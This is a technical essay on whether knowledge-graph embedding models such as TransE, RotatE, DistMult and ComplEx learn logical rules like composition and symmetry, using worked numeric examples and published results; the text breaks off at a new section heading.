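# Whether embedding models trained on knowledge-graph facts learn logical rules

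## Facts, rules and the models that factorise them

A knowledge graph is a set of facts of the form relation(subject, object). The fact mother(Alice, Eve), for instance, records that Alice is Eve's mother. Suppose the graph also contains mother(Eve, Bob). Anyone who reads the two facts can add grandmother(Alice, Bob). A computer program can deduce it only if it also has a rule that joins them:

∀x ∀y ∀z  mother(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z) ⇒ grandmother(x, z)

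In words, for any people x, y and z, if x is the mother of y and y is the mother of z, then x is a grandmother of z.

Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, use this example to raise a question about latent factor models, which are widely used to fill gaps in knowledge graphs. A latent factor model learns a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for every entity (here, every person) and every relation, and combines these numbers into a score for any possible fact. The model is given no rules and stores none explicitly, yet such models often give high scores to true facts that were absent from their training data. The question is whether training on facts makes a model behave as if it had the rules behind them, or whether the high scores have some other source.

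*Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Freebase, a graph of general knowledge that researchers have used heavily, over 70% of people have no recorded place of birth and over 99% have no recorded ethnicity. Link prediction is the task of inferring such missing facts from the ones present. To measure how well a model does this, researchers train it on most of the known facts, use a small validation set to choose its settings, and test it on facts held out from training.

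### Deduction, rule search and factorisation

In this field, a rule is an if-then statement over relations that holds for all entities. *SLogic* (2025), a paper on rule learning, uses the standard form, the Horn clause, which joins its premises by "and" and has a single conclusion. In Alice's case, the premises of the grandmother rule are the facts mother(Alice, Eve) and mother(Eve, Bob). The rule is an example of composition, where r(a,b) and s(b,c) imply t(a,c). Two simpler forms are as common: symmetry, where r(a,b) implies r(b,a), as with marriage, and inversion, where r(a,b) implies s(b,a), as with parent and child. Several rules can also have the same conclusion. Alice would also be Bob's grandmother if she were his father's mother.

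Deduction is mechanical once the rules are known, but many knowledge graphs contain only facts. Someone then has to write the rules by hand, or a program has to find them. Inductive logic programming is the older field that develops such programs. A rule miner in this tradition, such as AMIE, checks how often the graph contains a candidate rule's conclusion when it contains the premises, and keeps the rules for which this happens often enough. These rules don't name specific entities, so they apply equally well to entities added to the graph later, an advantage that *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) stresses.

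Finding rules requires a large search. FB15k, a benchmark drawn from Freebase, has 1,345 relations, which allows about 2.4 billion compositions of two relations into a third. Rule-mining programs skip most of these, but the computation still grows quickly as rules get longer. Real rules also have exceptions. Someone born in Athens, which is in Greece, need not be Greek, so a usable system has to attach some measure of confidence to what it infers.

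Latent factor models avoid the search. Niu, Li and Lin (2025), in *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, write that embedding methods scale well but have poor explainability, since they represent symbols as numbers. An entity added after training also has no embedding, so the model cannot score facts about it without further training, whereas a rule engine would need only the new entity's facts.

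### Facts as a three-way table

The word "factorise" comes from a particular way of laying out the data. Give each relation a square table with one row for every possible subject and one column for every possible object. Write +1 in a cell if the fact is true and −1 if it is false. For the relation mother the table looks like this:

| mother | Alice | Eve | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | +1 | −1 |
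| Eve | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Bob | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The table for grandmother has a single +1, in Alice's row and Bob's column. Stacked, the two tables form a three-way array (a tensor) of 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cells. In practice many of the cells are blank, and link prediction means filling them in. Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, treated relational learning as factorising such an array. Their model approximates the stack by products of small vectors and matrices, much as a film recommender approximates a table of viewers' film ratings.

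FB15k has 14,951 entities, and its array has about 300 billion cells, of which the benchmark lists fewer than 600,000 as true. The smallest models described below compress the whole array into under a million learned numbers. A latent factor model uses the same few numbers for Alice in every cell that involves her, and the same few for mother in every cell of that relation. Its inferences about blank cells all come from this sharing. The rank K, which is the length of the entity embeddings, limits how much the model can store.

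### Seven scoring functions

The models differ mainly in how they turn embeddings into a score, where a higher score means a more plausible fact. Below, eₛ and eₒ are the embeddings of the subject and object, the relation is represented by a vector wᵣ or a matrix Wᵣ, and sums run over the K components.

| Model | Score of r(s, o) | Numbers per relation | Numbers per entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP | Σₖ wᵣₖ uₛₖ vₒₖ | K | 2K |
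| RESCAL | eₛᵀ Wᵣ eₒ | K² | K |
| TransE | −‖eₛ + wᵣ − eₒ‖ | K | K |
| DistMult | Σₖ wᵣₖ eₛₖ eₒₖ | K | K |
| ComplEx | Re(Σₖ wᵣₖ eₛₖ ēₒₖ) | 2K | 2K |
| RotatE | −‖eₛ ∘ wᵣ − eₒ‖ | K angles | 2K |
| F model | Σₖ wᵣₖ pₛₒₖ | K | K per pair of entities |

CP (canonical polyadic decomposition, a general method from 1927) gives each entity one vector u as a subject and another vector v as an object, so it treats Alice the mother and Alice the daughter as unrelated. RESCAL, the model of Nickel and his co-authors, keeps one vector per entity and lets any component of the subject's vector interact with any component of the object's, with a separate weight for each combination. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, report that RESCAL has 87.8 million parameters on FB15k, against 0.81 million for their own model, TransE. TransE represents a relation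 as a fixed displacement, so the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should be near the object's vector.

*Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) introduced DistMult, which keeps only the diagonal of RESCAL's matrix and so assumes that only matching components interact. As a result, the score stays the same when subject and object are swapped. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) introduced ComplEx, which removes this symmetry by using complex numbers. It assumes that an entity's vector as an object is the conjugate of its vector as a subject, meaning that the imaginary parts change sign, and it uses the real part of the result as the score. For example, with one-component vectors, if Alice is 1, Eve is i and the relation is i, the score from Alice to Eve is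 Re(i · 1 · (−i)) = 1, and the score from Eve to Alice is Re(i · i · 1) = −1.

*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also uses complex numbers. It represents a relation as a rotation of each component of the subject by a fixed angle, so every component of wᵣ has length 1 (∘ stands for multiplication component by component). The F model differs from the others because it gives a vector p to each pair of entities and none to single entities. It assumes that the relations of a pair are predictable from other relations of the same pair, so if Alice and Bob never occur together in training, it has no information for predicting how they are related.

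A DistMult score is easy to work out by hand at K = 2. Let Alice be (1, 2), Eve (2, 1) and Bob (1, 3), and let the vector for mother be (3, −1). Then:

- mother(Alice, Eve) scores 3·1·2 + (−1)·2·1 = 4
- mother(Eve, Bob) scores 3·2·1 + (−1)·1·3 = 3
- mother(Alice, Bob) scores 3·1·1 + (−1)·2·3 = −3

With zero as the threshold, the model classifies all three correctly. But mother(Eve, Alice) also scores 4, because its score uses the same products, and no choice of numbers can give the two directions different scores.

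### Training

Nobody chooses the numbers by hand, of course. Training starts from random embeddings and adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the known cells. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) first turns a score into a probability, so that a score of 4 means a 98% chance that the fact is true. In the version that Trouillon and colleagues use in the 2019 study, a fact with truth value y (+1 or −1) and score φ costs

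log(1 + exp(−yφ)) + λ‖Θ‖²

where Θ stands for the embeddings that occur in that fact. Leaving λ aside, a true fact with a score of 4 costs 0.018 and a false fact with the same score costs 4.018. DistMult's problem with direction has a price in these terms. If mother(Alice, Eve) and mother(Eve, Alice) are both in the training set, one as true and one as false, the cheapest common score is 0, at a joint cost of 1.386. The model then rates both at 50%.

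The term with λ is regularisation, which penalises large embedding values. It discourages a model from fitting the training facts just by making its embeddings larger. The 2019 study tried eight values of λ, from 0 to 0.3, and kept the one that performed best on the validation set. For TransE, it instead fixed every entity vector at length 1, following Bordes and his co-authors.

Training requires false facts as well as true ones, because otherwise a model could minimise the loss by scoring every fact high. Knowledge graphs rarely list false facts, so researchers usually create them by randomly replacing one of the two entities in a true fact. For example, they might change mother(Alice, Eve) to mother(Bob, Eve) and treat the result as false. Yang and colleagues create two corrupted versions of each true fact, one with a new subject and one with a new object. Some of these may be true, because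 a knowledge graph can omit true facts. Synthetic data avoid this problem because whoever generates a family tree knows whether each possible fact is true.

Bordes and colleagues used a different loss, which requires only that a true fact score higher than its corrupted version by a set margin. Trouillon and colleagues found that the logistic loss worked better, and the choice of loss affects which regularities a low-rank model can learn.

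### Two measures of success

Average precision measures how well a model's scores rank true test facts above false ones. We sort the facts from highest to lowest score, calculate the share of facts that are true up to and including each true fact, and average these shares. If the list has two true facts, in first and third place, the result is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A perfect ordering gives 1, and a random one gives about 0.5 when half the facts are true. The full definition is the area under the precision-recall curve.

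Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how highly a model ranks the correct answers to queries such as grandmother(?, Bob). The evaluator puts every entity in the graph in place of the question mark, sorts by score, and divides 1 by the rank of the correct answer. MRR is the average of these values over all queries, so ranks of 1, 2 and 10 on three queries give 0.53. Bob has two grandmothers, so a strict count would penalise a model for placing the other one first. Most papers therefore use the "filtered" version that Bordes and his co-authors proposed, which leaves out any other answers listed as true in the data. Rossi and colleagues point out that under the most lenient treatment of ties, a model that gives every entity the same score gets a perfect result.

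MRR can be computed from true held-out facts alone, which makes it the natural measure for real graphs, while average precision also requires facts reliably known to be false and so fits synthetic data better. With synthetic data, the experimenter also knows the rules that generated the facts. Trouillon et al. run those rules through a logic engine that assigns each test fact probability 1 if it follows from the known facts, 0 if its negation follows, and 0.5 otherwise. No method could achieve a higher average precision than this engine from the same facts, except by luck.

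### Express, capture, induce

Papers on embedding models make three claims that sound alike: that a model can express the facts, that it can capture a rule, and that training makes it induce the rule. These claims need different evidence, but papers often conflate them.

A model can express a set of facts if some setting of its parameters scores exactly those facts as true. This is a claim about the model's capacity, so it can be settled by proof. In *BoxE*, Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) call a model fully expressive if it can do this for any division of facts into true and false. ComplEx is fully expressive, given enough dimensions, but TransE and DistMult are not. Abboud and colleagues also warn that a fully expressive model can memorise its training data.

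The hand-made DistMult example shows that a model can express facts without capturing the rules that connect them. If we add the vector (−2, 1) for grandmother, grandmother(Alice, Bob) scores 4, while grandmother(Alice, Eve) and grandmother(Eve, Bob) score −2 and −1, which are all correct. If we change the vector to (2, −1), grandmother(Alice, Bob) drops to −4, but the scores for mother stay the same. The first vector fitted the grandmother facts, but nothing tied them to the facts about mothers.

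A model captures a rule if some setting of its parameters makes the conclusion score as true whenever the premises do, for all entities. The evidence is again a proof, here about how the parameters of different relations must be related. In RotatE, for example, the angles of two relations must add up to the angles of their composition. Abboud and his co-authors also require that the setting not force unwanted extra rules on the model. In *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024) studied methods that embed general axioms along with facts, and found cases where a method is fully expressive and can capture certain patterns, "but not within the same model". They also distinguish what some embedding can do from what every embedding is guaranteed to do. Results on captured rules in this literature almost always show only that some embedding can satisfy the rule.

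A model induces a rule if training on facts alone leads it to predict held-out conclusions because of their premise facts. A proof about which parameter settings are available cannot establish this, since training may reach different ones. Sun and colleagues state as a lemma that RotatE "can infer the composition pattern". Their proof assumes three facts that fit the rotation equations exactly and derives the condition on the angles. Training pulls true facts within a margin and pushes corrupted ones out, rather than fitting facts exactly, so whether the trained angles satisfy the condition is an empirical question. Sun and colleagues do inspect the angles of trained models, but the lemma itself is about capture.

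Induction also depends on much more than the scoring function. On FB15k, the DistMult model of Yang and colleagues ranked the correct entity among its top ten answers 57.7% of the time. Three years later, Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst reached 89.3% in *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) with better training and the same scoring function, so what DistMult could express or capture had not changed.

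High scores on held-out facts are necessary evidence for induction, but weak evidence on their own. Sun and his co-authors report an MRR of 0.798 for DistMult and 0.797 for RotatE on FB15k, where inverse relations are common, even though DistMult cannot capture inversion. They attribute this to the subjects and objects in FB15k being mostly different types of thing. DistMult gives nationality(USA, Obama) the same score as nationality(Obama, USA), but a country is never a plausible subject of nationality, so the mistake hardly lowers its MRR.

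A convincing test has to rule out such shortcuts. For the grandmother rule, the training data should include mother(Alice, Eve) and mother(Eve, Bob) but not grandmother(Alice, Bob) or grandson(Bob, Alice), since a model could infer the first of these from the second by inversion. Alice should also not be the grandmother in too many training facts, or a model could do well by favouring her as the subject whatever the object. The experimenter then deletes mother(Eve, Bob), retrains the model and checks whether the score for grandmother(Alice, Bob) falls. If the score stays high, the prediction did not depend on that premise.

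## How relation parameters can hold a rule

A rule applies to all entities, so a model would have to hold it in a relation's vector or matrix, which all facts of that relation share, rather than in an entity's embedding, which describes only that entity. Symmetry and antisymmetry, where r(a,b) implies that r(b,a) is false, each restrict the parameters of a single relation. Inversion links the parameters of two relations, and composition links those of three. The exact conditions depend on the scoring function, and some of the conditions for composition guarantee less than they seem to.

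### Relations as movements: TransE and RotatE

TransE represents a relation as a shift of the subject's vector, and RotatE represents it as a rotation. If the model fits every true fact exactly, this movement takes the subject to the object. In that case, a relation is symmetric if applying its movement twice returns a vector to where it started. Two relations are inverses if one movement undoes the other. A relation is the composition of two others if its movement equals theirs applied in sequence.

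For TransE, the condition for composition is w₁ + w₂ = w₃. In a two-dimensional example, suppose Alice is at (0, 0) and the vector for mother is (1, 0). Then mother(Alice, Eve) puts Eve at (1, 0), and mother(Eve, Bob) puts Bob at (2, 0). If the vector for grandmother is (2, 0), adding it to Alice's vector gives Bob's, so the held-out fact grandmother(Alice, Bob) has a distance of 0, the best possible score. The same is true of any other chain of two mother facts, because the starting point makes no difference.

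But suppose Bob has a sister, Carol. Since mother(Eve, Carol) is true, Carol must also be at (2, 0), so the model gives both siblings the same scores. If Carol has a daughter, Dana, then mother(Bob, Dana) scores as high as mother(Carol, Dana). RotatE has the same problem, since a rotation also sends Eve to a single point.

In practice, training only brings true facts close to their targets, so siblings need not end up at the same point. In Sun and colleagues' results on FB15k, RotatE's MRR for predicting the object was 0.872 for one-to-one relations and 0.611 for relations with several objects per subject. ComplEx's MRR also dropped, from 0.826 to 0.661, even though ComplEx doesn't send a subject to a single point. Much of RotatE's drop therefore probably comes from harder queries, though its drop was larger.

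TransE can easily represent inverse relations by making one relation's vector the negative of the other's, but symmetric relations are harder. If Alice is married to Adam, then Alice + w = Adam and Adam + w = Alice, so 2w = 0, and a zero vector puts spouses on the same point. Trouillon and colleagues point out one other way to give both directions the same score, which is to make the difference between the two entities orthogonal to w. For example, if w is (0, 1), Alice is (0, 0) and Adam is (1, 0), both directions have a distance of 1.41. But married(Alice, Alice) has a distance of 1, so the model scores Alice as a better match for herself than Adam. The orthogonality would also have to hold for every couple at once. When they trained TransE on symmetric data, the relation vector became zero.

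In RotatE, a relation is symmetric if each of its angles is 0° or 180°, because applying either rotation twice restores the original vector. Spouses can still have distinct vectors if at least one angle is 180°. A relation with K angles can be symmetric in 2ᴷ ways, so marriage and friendship can both be symmetric and have different angles. Inverse relations have opposite angles, and composing relations adds their angles, so a 30° rotation followed by a 45° rotation gives 75°.

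*SMART* (Amouzouvi, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends this scheme to reflections and scalings. A reflection is its own inverse, so it always represents a symmetric relation, while a scaling by s has 1/s as its inverse. The paper also discusses the order in which relations are chained. Shifts can be added in any order, and so can RotatE's angles, so either kind of model, if it fits "mother, then father" exactly, assigns the same parameters to "father, then mother". The first chain leads from a paternal grandmother to her grandchild and the second from a maternal grandfather, so the model cannot distinguish the two relations. *SMART* gives an example from company ownership. Controlling a firm that owns shares in another can confer voting rights in the second firm, but owning shares in a firm that controls another need not.

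### Relations as matrices: RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx

In RESCAL, the score of r(s,o) is eₛᵀWeₒ. Swapping subject and object has the same effect as transposing W, so a relation is symmetric if W = Wᵀ, and two relations are inverses if W₂ = W₁ᵀ. If W = −Wᵀ, swapping the entities reverses the sign of the score. For example, if W has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), Alice's vector is (1, 0) and Eve's is (0, 1), then the score is 1 from Alice to Eve and −1 from Eve to Alice.

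This last condition is stronger than antisymmetry requires. With zero as the threshold, it makes r true in exactly one direction for any two entities, unless both scores are exactly 0. That suits "older than" but not "mother of", since most pairs of people are not mother and child. RESCAL can avoid this problem by fixing one component of every entity's vector at 1 and giving that component a negative weight, −c. This lowers every score by c, so r can be false in both directions but still cannot be true in both.

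DistMult's matrix is diagonal, so it always equals its own transpose. Wang, Gemulla and Li (2017) conclude from this in *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* that DistMult can represent only symmetric relations. In CP, by contrast, only a zero relation vector gives both directions of a relation the same score for all possible entities, because each entity has separate vectors as subject and as object.

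ComplEx separates the two cases neatly. Write one component of the relation as w = p + iq. Its contribution to the score is

p · Re(eₛēₒ) − q · Im(eₛēₒ)

Swapping subject and object turns eₛēₒ into its conjugate, which changes only the sign of the imaginary part. So a relation with only real components is symmetric, one with only imaginary components has a score that changes sign when the entities are swapped, and two relations are inverses if their vectors are conjugates. In effect, the real parts represent how well two entities match and the imaginary parts represent the relation's direction, and a relation like mother can use both.

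For composition, the natural candidate is W₁W₂ = W₃. To see why, give Alice, Eve and Bob a dimension each, so that their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and use the truth table of mother as its matrix, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| mother | Alice | Eve | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by itself gives the truth table of grandmother, a matrix whose only 1 is in Alice's row and Bob's column. In general, each cell of the product counts the people who link the two entities. This works for any graph, but it needs one dimension per entity. Wang and colleagues use the same construction to prove that RESCAL, with that many dimensions, can represent any ranking of facts.

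The conditions so far, with those for TransE and RotatE assuming an exact fit, are:

| Model | Symmetry | Antisymmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | w = 0 | w ≠ 0 | w₂ = −w₁ | w₃ = w₁ + w₂ |
| RotatE | every angle 0° or 180° | some other angle | θ₂ = −θ₁ | θ₃ = θ₁ + θ₂ |
| RESCAL | W = Wᵀ | W = −Wᵀ | W₂ = W₁ᵀ | W₃ = W₁W₂ (no guarantee) |
| DistMult | always | never | only if w₂ = w₁ | w₃ = w₁ ∘ w₂ (no guarantee) |
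| ComplEx | w real | w imaginary | w₂ = w̄₁ | w₃ = w₁ ∘ w₂ (no guarantee) |

### Why a matching product does not guarantee composition

Once entities have to share dimensions, the product condition can hold while the rule fails. Take RESCAL in two dimensions and let both premise relations have the identity matrix. Their product is the identity too, so give the conclusion relation the same matrix. Every score is now just the dot product of two entity vectors. With a = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (−0.5, 1):

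- r₁(a, b) scores 1·1 + 0·1 = 1
- r₂(b, c) scores 1·(−0.5) + 1·1 = 0.5
- r₃(a, c) scores 1·(−0.5) + 0·1 = −0.5

Both premise facts are true and the conclusion is false, even though W₁W₂ = W₃ holds exactly. The same numbers give a counterexample for DistMult with both weights equal to 1, and for ComplEx with a single component and w = 1, where a = 1, b = 1 + i and c = −0.5 + i.

Raising the probability of the premises doesn't raise that of the conclusion. If b is (10, 10) instead, the premises score 10 and 5, which are probabilities above 99%. The conclusion still scores −0.5, or 38%, because b does not occur in it.

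Apart from zero matrices, only matrices formed by multiplying a single column by a single row can guarantee the rule for all vectors. Given a and c, the premises are both true if b has a positive dot product with W₁ᵀa and with W₂c. Such a b exists unless one of these two vectors is zero or they point in opposite directions. If they do not lie on one line, there is a suitable b for a and c, and another for −a and c. The conclusion would then have to score positive in both cases, which is impossible because replacing a with −a reverses its sign. So W₁ᵀa and W₂c must lie on the same line for every a and c, which requires matrices of this form. Such a matrix divides subjects into two groups and objects into two groups, and makes the relation true when the groups match, which is far too coarse for mother.

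So in any realistic case, a guarantee must depend partly on where the entity vectors lie. Suppose they all have length 1 and the relation matrices only rotate. Each score is then the cosine of an angle, and if both premises score above 0.71, both angles are below 45°. The angle for the conclusion is then below 90°, so its score is positive. Wang and his co-authors prove a related result, that a RESCAL model of rank 2K + 1 can reproduce every ranking that a TransE model of rank K produces. The construction stores each entity's squared length as an extra component of its vector. RESCAL can therefore handle composition as well as TransE does, but only if its entity vectors satisfy a constraint that its scoring function does not impose.

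Sun and his co-authors list DistMult and ComplEx as unable to infer composition, and argue that ComplEx doesn't map each subject to one object. *Regex Queries over Incomplete Knowledge Bases* (2020) classifies them the same way in a table. This is right if "infer" means that the relation parameters alone guarantee the conclusion. But a trained ComplEx model may still predict such conclusions well, because training also sets the entity vectors.

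Distance models have a milder version of the same weakness. Amouzouvi and colleagues say that a model infers a rule if positive scores for the premises force a positive score for the conclusion, a test that the identity matrices fail. But their own model's scores are negative distances, which are never positive, so the test needs a different threshold. Suppose TransE counts a fact as true when its distance is below 0.5. Mother is still at (1, 0) and grandmother at (2, 0), while Alice is at (0, 0), Eve at (1.4, 0) and Bob at (2.8, 0). Each premise is off by 0.4 and counts as true, but the conclusion is off by 0.8 and counts as false. Unlike in RESCAL, the conclusion's error can't exceed the sum of the premises' errors, so in TransE a close fit on the premises ensures a fairly close fit on the conclusion.

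### A rank test for three of the rules

*Knowledge Graph Completion by Intermediate Variables Regularization* (Xiao and Cao, 2025) gives a general test for whether a model can capture symmetry, antisymmetry and inversion. The test covers DistMult, ComplEx and related models, which split each embedding into P parts. DistMult has P = 1, and ComplEx has P = 2, the real and imaginary parts. The score is a weighted sum of products, each of which takes one part from the subject, one from the relation and one from the object. The weights form a P × P × P array, the core tensor, and determine which rules the model can capture.

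To apply the test, we write the weights as a matrix M with one row for each pairing of a subject part with an object part, and one column for each part of the relation. For ComplEx:

| Subject part, object part | Relation, real | Relation, imaginary |
|---|---|---|
| real, real | 1 | 0 |
| real, imaginary | 0 | 1 |
| imaginary, real | 0 | −1 |
| imaginary, imaginary | 1 | 0 |

Let M′ be the same matrix with subject and object swapped, which here exchanges the second and third rows. A relation with parts r gives the same score in both directions if Mr = M′r, or (M − M′)r = 0. This equation has a solution other than r = 0 exactly when the columns of M − M′ are linearly dependent. The rank of a matrix, in the usual sense of the word, is the number of its linearly independent columns (K, the rank of a model, is a separate quantity). The three conditions are:

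- symmetry: rank(M − M′) < P
- antisymmetry: rank(M + M′) < P
- inversion: rank(M) = rank([M, M′]), where [M, M′] is the two matrices side by side

For ComplEx, the first column of M − M′ is zero and the second is (0, 2, −2, 0). The rank is 1, less than 2, and the solutions are relations with no imaginary part. The second column of M + M′ is zero, and the solutions are relations with no real part. For inversion, both ranks are 2. ComplEx passes all three tests, and the solutions match the conditions derived above.

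In DistMult, M and M′ are both the single number 1. The model passes the test for symmetry, since 1 − 1 has rank 0, and fails the test for antisymmetry, since 1 + 1 has rank 1. It also passes the test for inversion, although Sun and his co-authors list it as unable to handle that rule. It passes because the test only requires every relation to have some inverse, and in DistMult each relation is its own inverse. The model can make "parent of" and "child of" inverses only by making them the same symmetric relation. Abboud and colleagues would not count this as capturing the rule, since they require a model to satisfy it "exactly and exclusively".

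Xiao and Cao describe a model that passes the test for a rule as "able to learn" that rule, but the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and it does not cover composition. Passing the tests also seems unnecessary for good predictions. TuckER, another model in the family, learns its core tensor from data instead of fixing it in advance, and a core of random numbers with P of at least 3 would fail all three tests. Yet on WN18RR, a benchmark of relations between word meanings in which symmetry is common, TuckER had an MRR of 0.501, against 0.494 for ComplEx with the same regularisation. Training may move the core towards meeting the condition, or an approximate solution may be good enough.

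### How many examples fix a rule

These conditions describe what the parameters must look like, so the next thing to settle is how much data it takes to produce them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, argue that in TransE, RotatE and several later models a single example is enough. For TransE, write m for the vector of mother and g for that of grandmother, and suppose the model fits three facts exactly:

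- Alice + m = Eve
- Eve + m = Bob
- Alice + g = Bob

The first two give Alice + 2m = Bob, so g = 2m. This equation contains no entities, so any two facts about mothers that form a chain, in any family, give a perfect score to the corresponding grandmother fact.

RotatE and PairRE work the same way, except that the entities cancel by division rather than subtraction. PairRE gives each relation two vectors, multiplies the subject by one and the object by the other, and compares the results. Division is possible only where an entity's component is not zero, which the published proofs assume without stating. If Alice's third component in RotatE is 0, facts about her don't constrain a relation's third angle.

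This is essentially the argument that Sun and his co-authors gave for RotatE's ability to infer rules. Kim and Kim regard this ability as a defect, which they call pattern over-generalisation. Adopting a rule from one example helps a model if the rule holds for all entities, but if it holds for only some, the model will make false predictions about all the others.

Their remedy is a dense matrix, one in which any component of the subject can affect any component of the result. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the matrices of the two premise relations and the conclusion relation, and suppose again that the model fits true facts exactly, so that L₁ takes a subject to its object. For a chain from a through b to c, the premises give L₂L₁a = c and the conclusion gives L₃a = c. Subtracting one from the other gives

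(L₂L₁ − L₃)a = 0

Let E denote the matrix in brackets. The entity cancelled at this point in TransE, but here it stays, and the equation restricts E in only one direction.

For example, let L₂L₁ be the identity in two dimensions and let L₃ flip the sign of the second component. Then E has a single non-zero entry, a 2 in the bottom right corner. The rule holds for a starting entity at (1, 0), which E sends to zero, but fails for one at (0, 1), which E sends to (0, 2). Fitting another example that starts from (3, 0) would not constrain E further, since that vector is a multiple of (1, 0). If the model also fits an example that starts from (0, 1), E must be zero and the rule holds everywhere. In d dimensions, forcing E to be zero takes d linearly independent starting entities, because every other vector is a weighted sum of those. Kim and Kim's own model, PogRE, also shifts its vectors, which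 raises the number to d + 1. With fewer examples, the rule holds for all starting entities that are weighted sums of those already seen.

Kim and Kim checked whether entities in trained PogRE models are independent in this sense, and found that they nearly always are. In a 1,500-dimensional model, 1,500 randomly chosen entities spanned 1,497 dimensions on average. However, few rules have close to that many examples. In FB15k-237, a version of FB15k without inverse relations, Kim and Kim found 5,873 combinations of three relations with at least one instance of composition. About 65% of these had ten instances or fewer, and only 111 had more than 1,000. PogRE would need 1,501 independent starting entities there to guarantee that a rule holds for all entities, so the guarantee can apply to fewer than 2% of the combinations. On WN18RR it applies to none, since the model has 1,000 dimensions and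 no combination has more than 100 instances.

Both arguments also depend on the exact fit. For TransE, the conclusion still holds approximately when the errors are small. If each of the three original facts misses by at most ε, then w₁ + w₂ misses w₃ by at most 3ε. For a new chain whose premises also miss by at most ε, the conclusion misses by at most 5ε. But ε need not be small, because reducing it beyond a certain point barely lowers the training loss. In the settings that Sun and his co-authors chose for FB15k-237, a true fact at a distance of 4 has a loss of less than 0.01.

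Dense matrices are more sensitive to small errors. If E sends each of the d starting entities to within ε of zero, it can send a new entity that combines them with weights c₁, …, c_d as far from zero as ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can be large even when the starting entities are linearly independent. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are independent, but writing (0, 1) as a combination of them takes weights of −100 and 100, so an error of ε could grow to 200ε. Kim and Kim derive this bound and concede that nobody can know in advance how small the errors will be after training.

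TransE cannot exactly fit data in which a rule has exceptions. If the model fits one instance of the rule perfectly, it cannot fit another pair of premises perfectly and also give their conclusion a low score. Training on such data therefore produces a compromise, and the one-example proof doesn't determine what that compromise will be.

### Rules that hold only sometimes

Kim and Kim counted how often four compositions hold on FB15k-237:

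| Premises | Conclusion | Premise pairs | Conclusion also in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person was born in a place, which is in a country | the person has that nationality | 1,422 | 1,082 (76%) |
| a person acted in a film, which is from a country | the person has that nationality | 11,659 | 5,033 (43%) |
| a film's writer acted in another film | the second film is a prequel of the first | 74 | 13 (18%) |
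| a person directed a film, which has a prequel | the person acted in the prequel | 1,895 | 22 (1%) |

They call the first two universal and the last two local, though even the first has many exceptions or missing conclusions. A rule miner would use these same counts to compute a confidence for each rule. TransE has no confidence parameter and can represent confidence only by how close w₁ + w₂ is to w₃.

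To test whether trained models treat the two kinds alike, Kim and Kim plotted the difference between the two sides of PairRE's condition for composition. The differences clustered near zero for all four rules. But Kim and Kim should also have plotted three unrelated relations as a control. Each side of the condition is a product of three numbers, and if those numbers are small, the difference will be close to zero whatever the relations are.

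Their main measure is the over-generalisation ratio. They apply the two local rules to every pair of premises in the graph and leave out conclusions that were in the training data. They count a remaining conclusion as true if it is elsewhere in the graph and as false otherwise. The ratio is the model's average distance for the true conclusions divided by its average distance for the false ones. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not distinguish the two groups, and a lower ratio is better.

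TransE scored 0.927, RotatE 0.921, PairRE 0.917, CompoundE (which combines shifts, rotations and scalings) 0.910, and PogRE 0.869. This means true conclusions were about 7% closer than false ones in TransE and 13% closer in PogRE.

This is weak evidence. The two rules have only 35 recorded instances between them, so the averages for true conclusions probably rest on a few dozen facts at most. Some of the "false" conclusions may be true facts missing from the graph. A ratio of distances is also a poor way to compare models. Average distances of 5 and 6 give a ratio of 0.83, while 10 and 11 give 0.91, even though the gap is 1 in both cases. A model can also separate true conclusions from false ones without having learned the rule, for instance by learning which people act in films.

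A second comparison covers many more rules and fits the theory less well. For all rules with ten instances or fewer, the ratios were 0.851 for TransE, 0.866 for RotatE, 0.749 for PairRE, 0.744 for CompoundE and 0.707 for PogRE. The one-example proof applies to both RotatE and PairRE, yet PairRE's ratio is much closer to PogRE's than to RotatE's. Something other than the number of examples needed to determine a rule must account for most of these differences. The ratios would be near 1 if trained models behaved as the proof describes, but the highest is 0.866.

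PogRE predicts held-out facts better than the models that Kim and Kim compare it with. Its MRR on FB15k-237 is 0.369, against 0.338 for RotatE and 0.357 for CompoundE, which is PogRE without the dense matrix. However, Kim and Kim list ComplEx at 0.247 on this benchmark, while Xiao and Cao report 0.348 for plain ComplEx and 0.370 with their regularisation. Regularisation explains only about 0.02 of the gap between 0.247 and 0.370, so most of it must come from other differences between the set-ups. The dense matrix may improve prediction, but other changes can produce gains as large as PogRE's gain over CompoundE.

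Kim and Kim also acknowledge that the number of examples is an unreliable guide to whether a rule is universal. Marriage is always symmetric, but FB15k-237 has only 342 instances of that symmetry, and PogRE needs 1,501. In YAGO3-10, a graph drawn largely from Wikipedia, "is located in" holds in both directions in 5,742 instances, although the relation is not symmetric in general. PogRE did worse than CompoundE on two of three benchmarks for facts whose relations follow universal but rare rules. It also did worse on facts whose relations follow common but local rules, with an MRR of 0.172 against 0.185.

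## Which sets of rules one model can hold together

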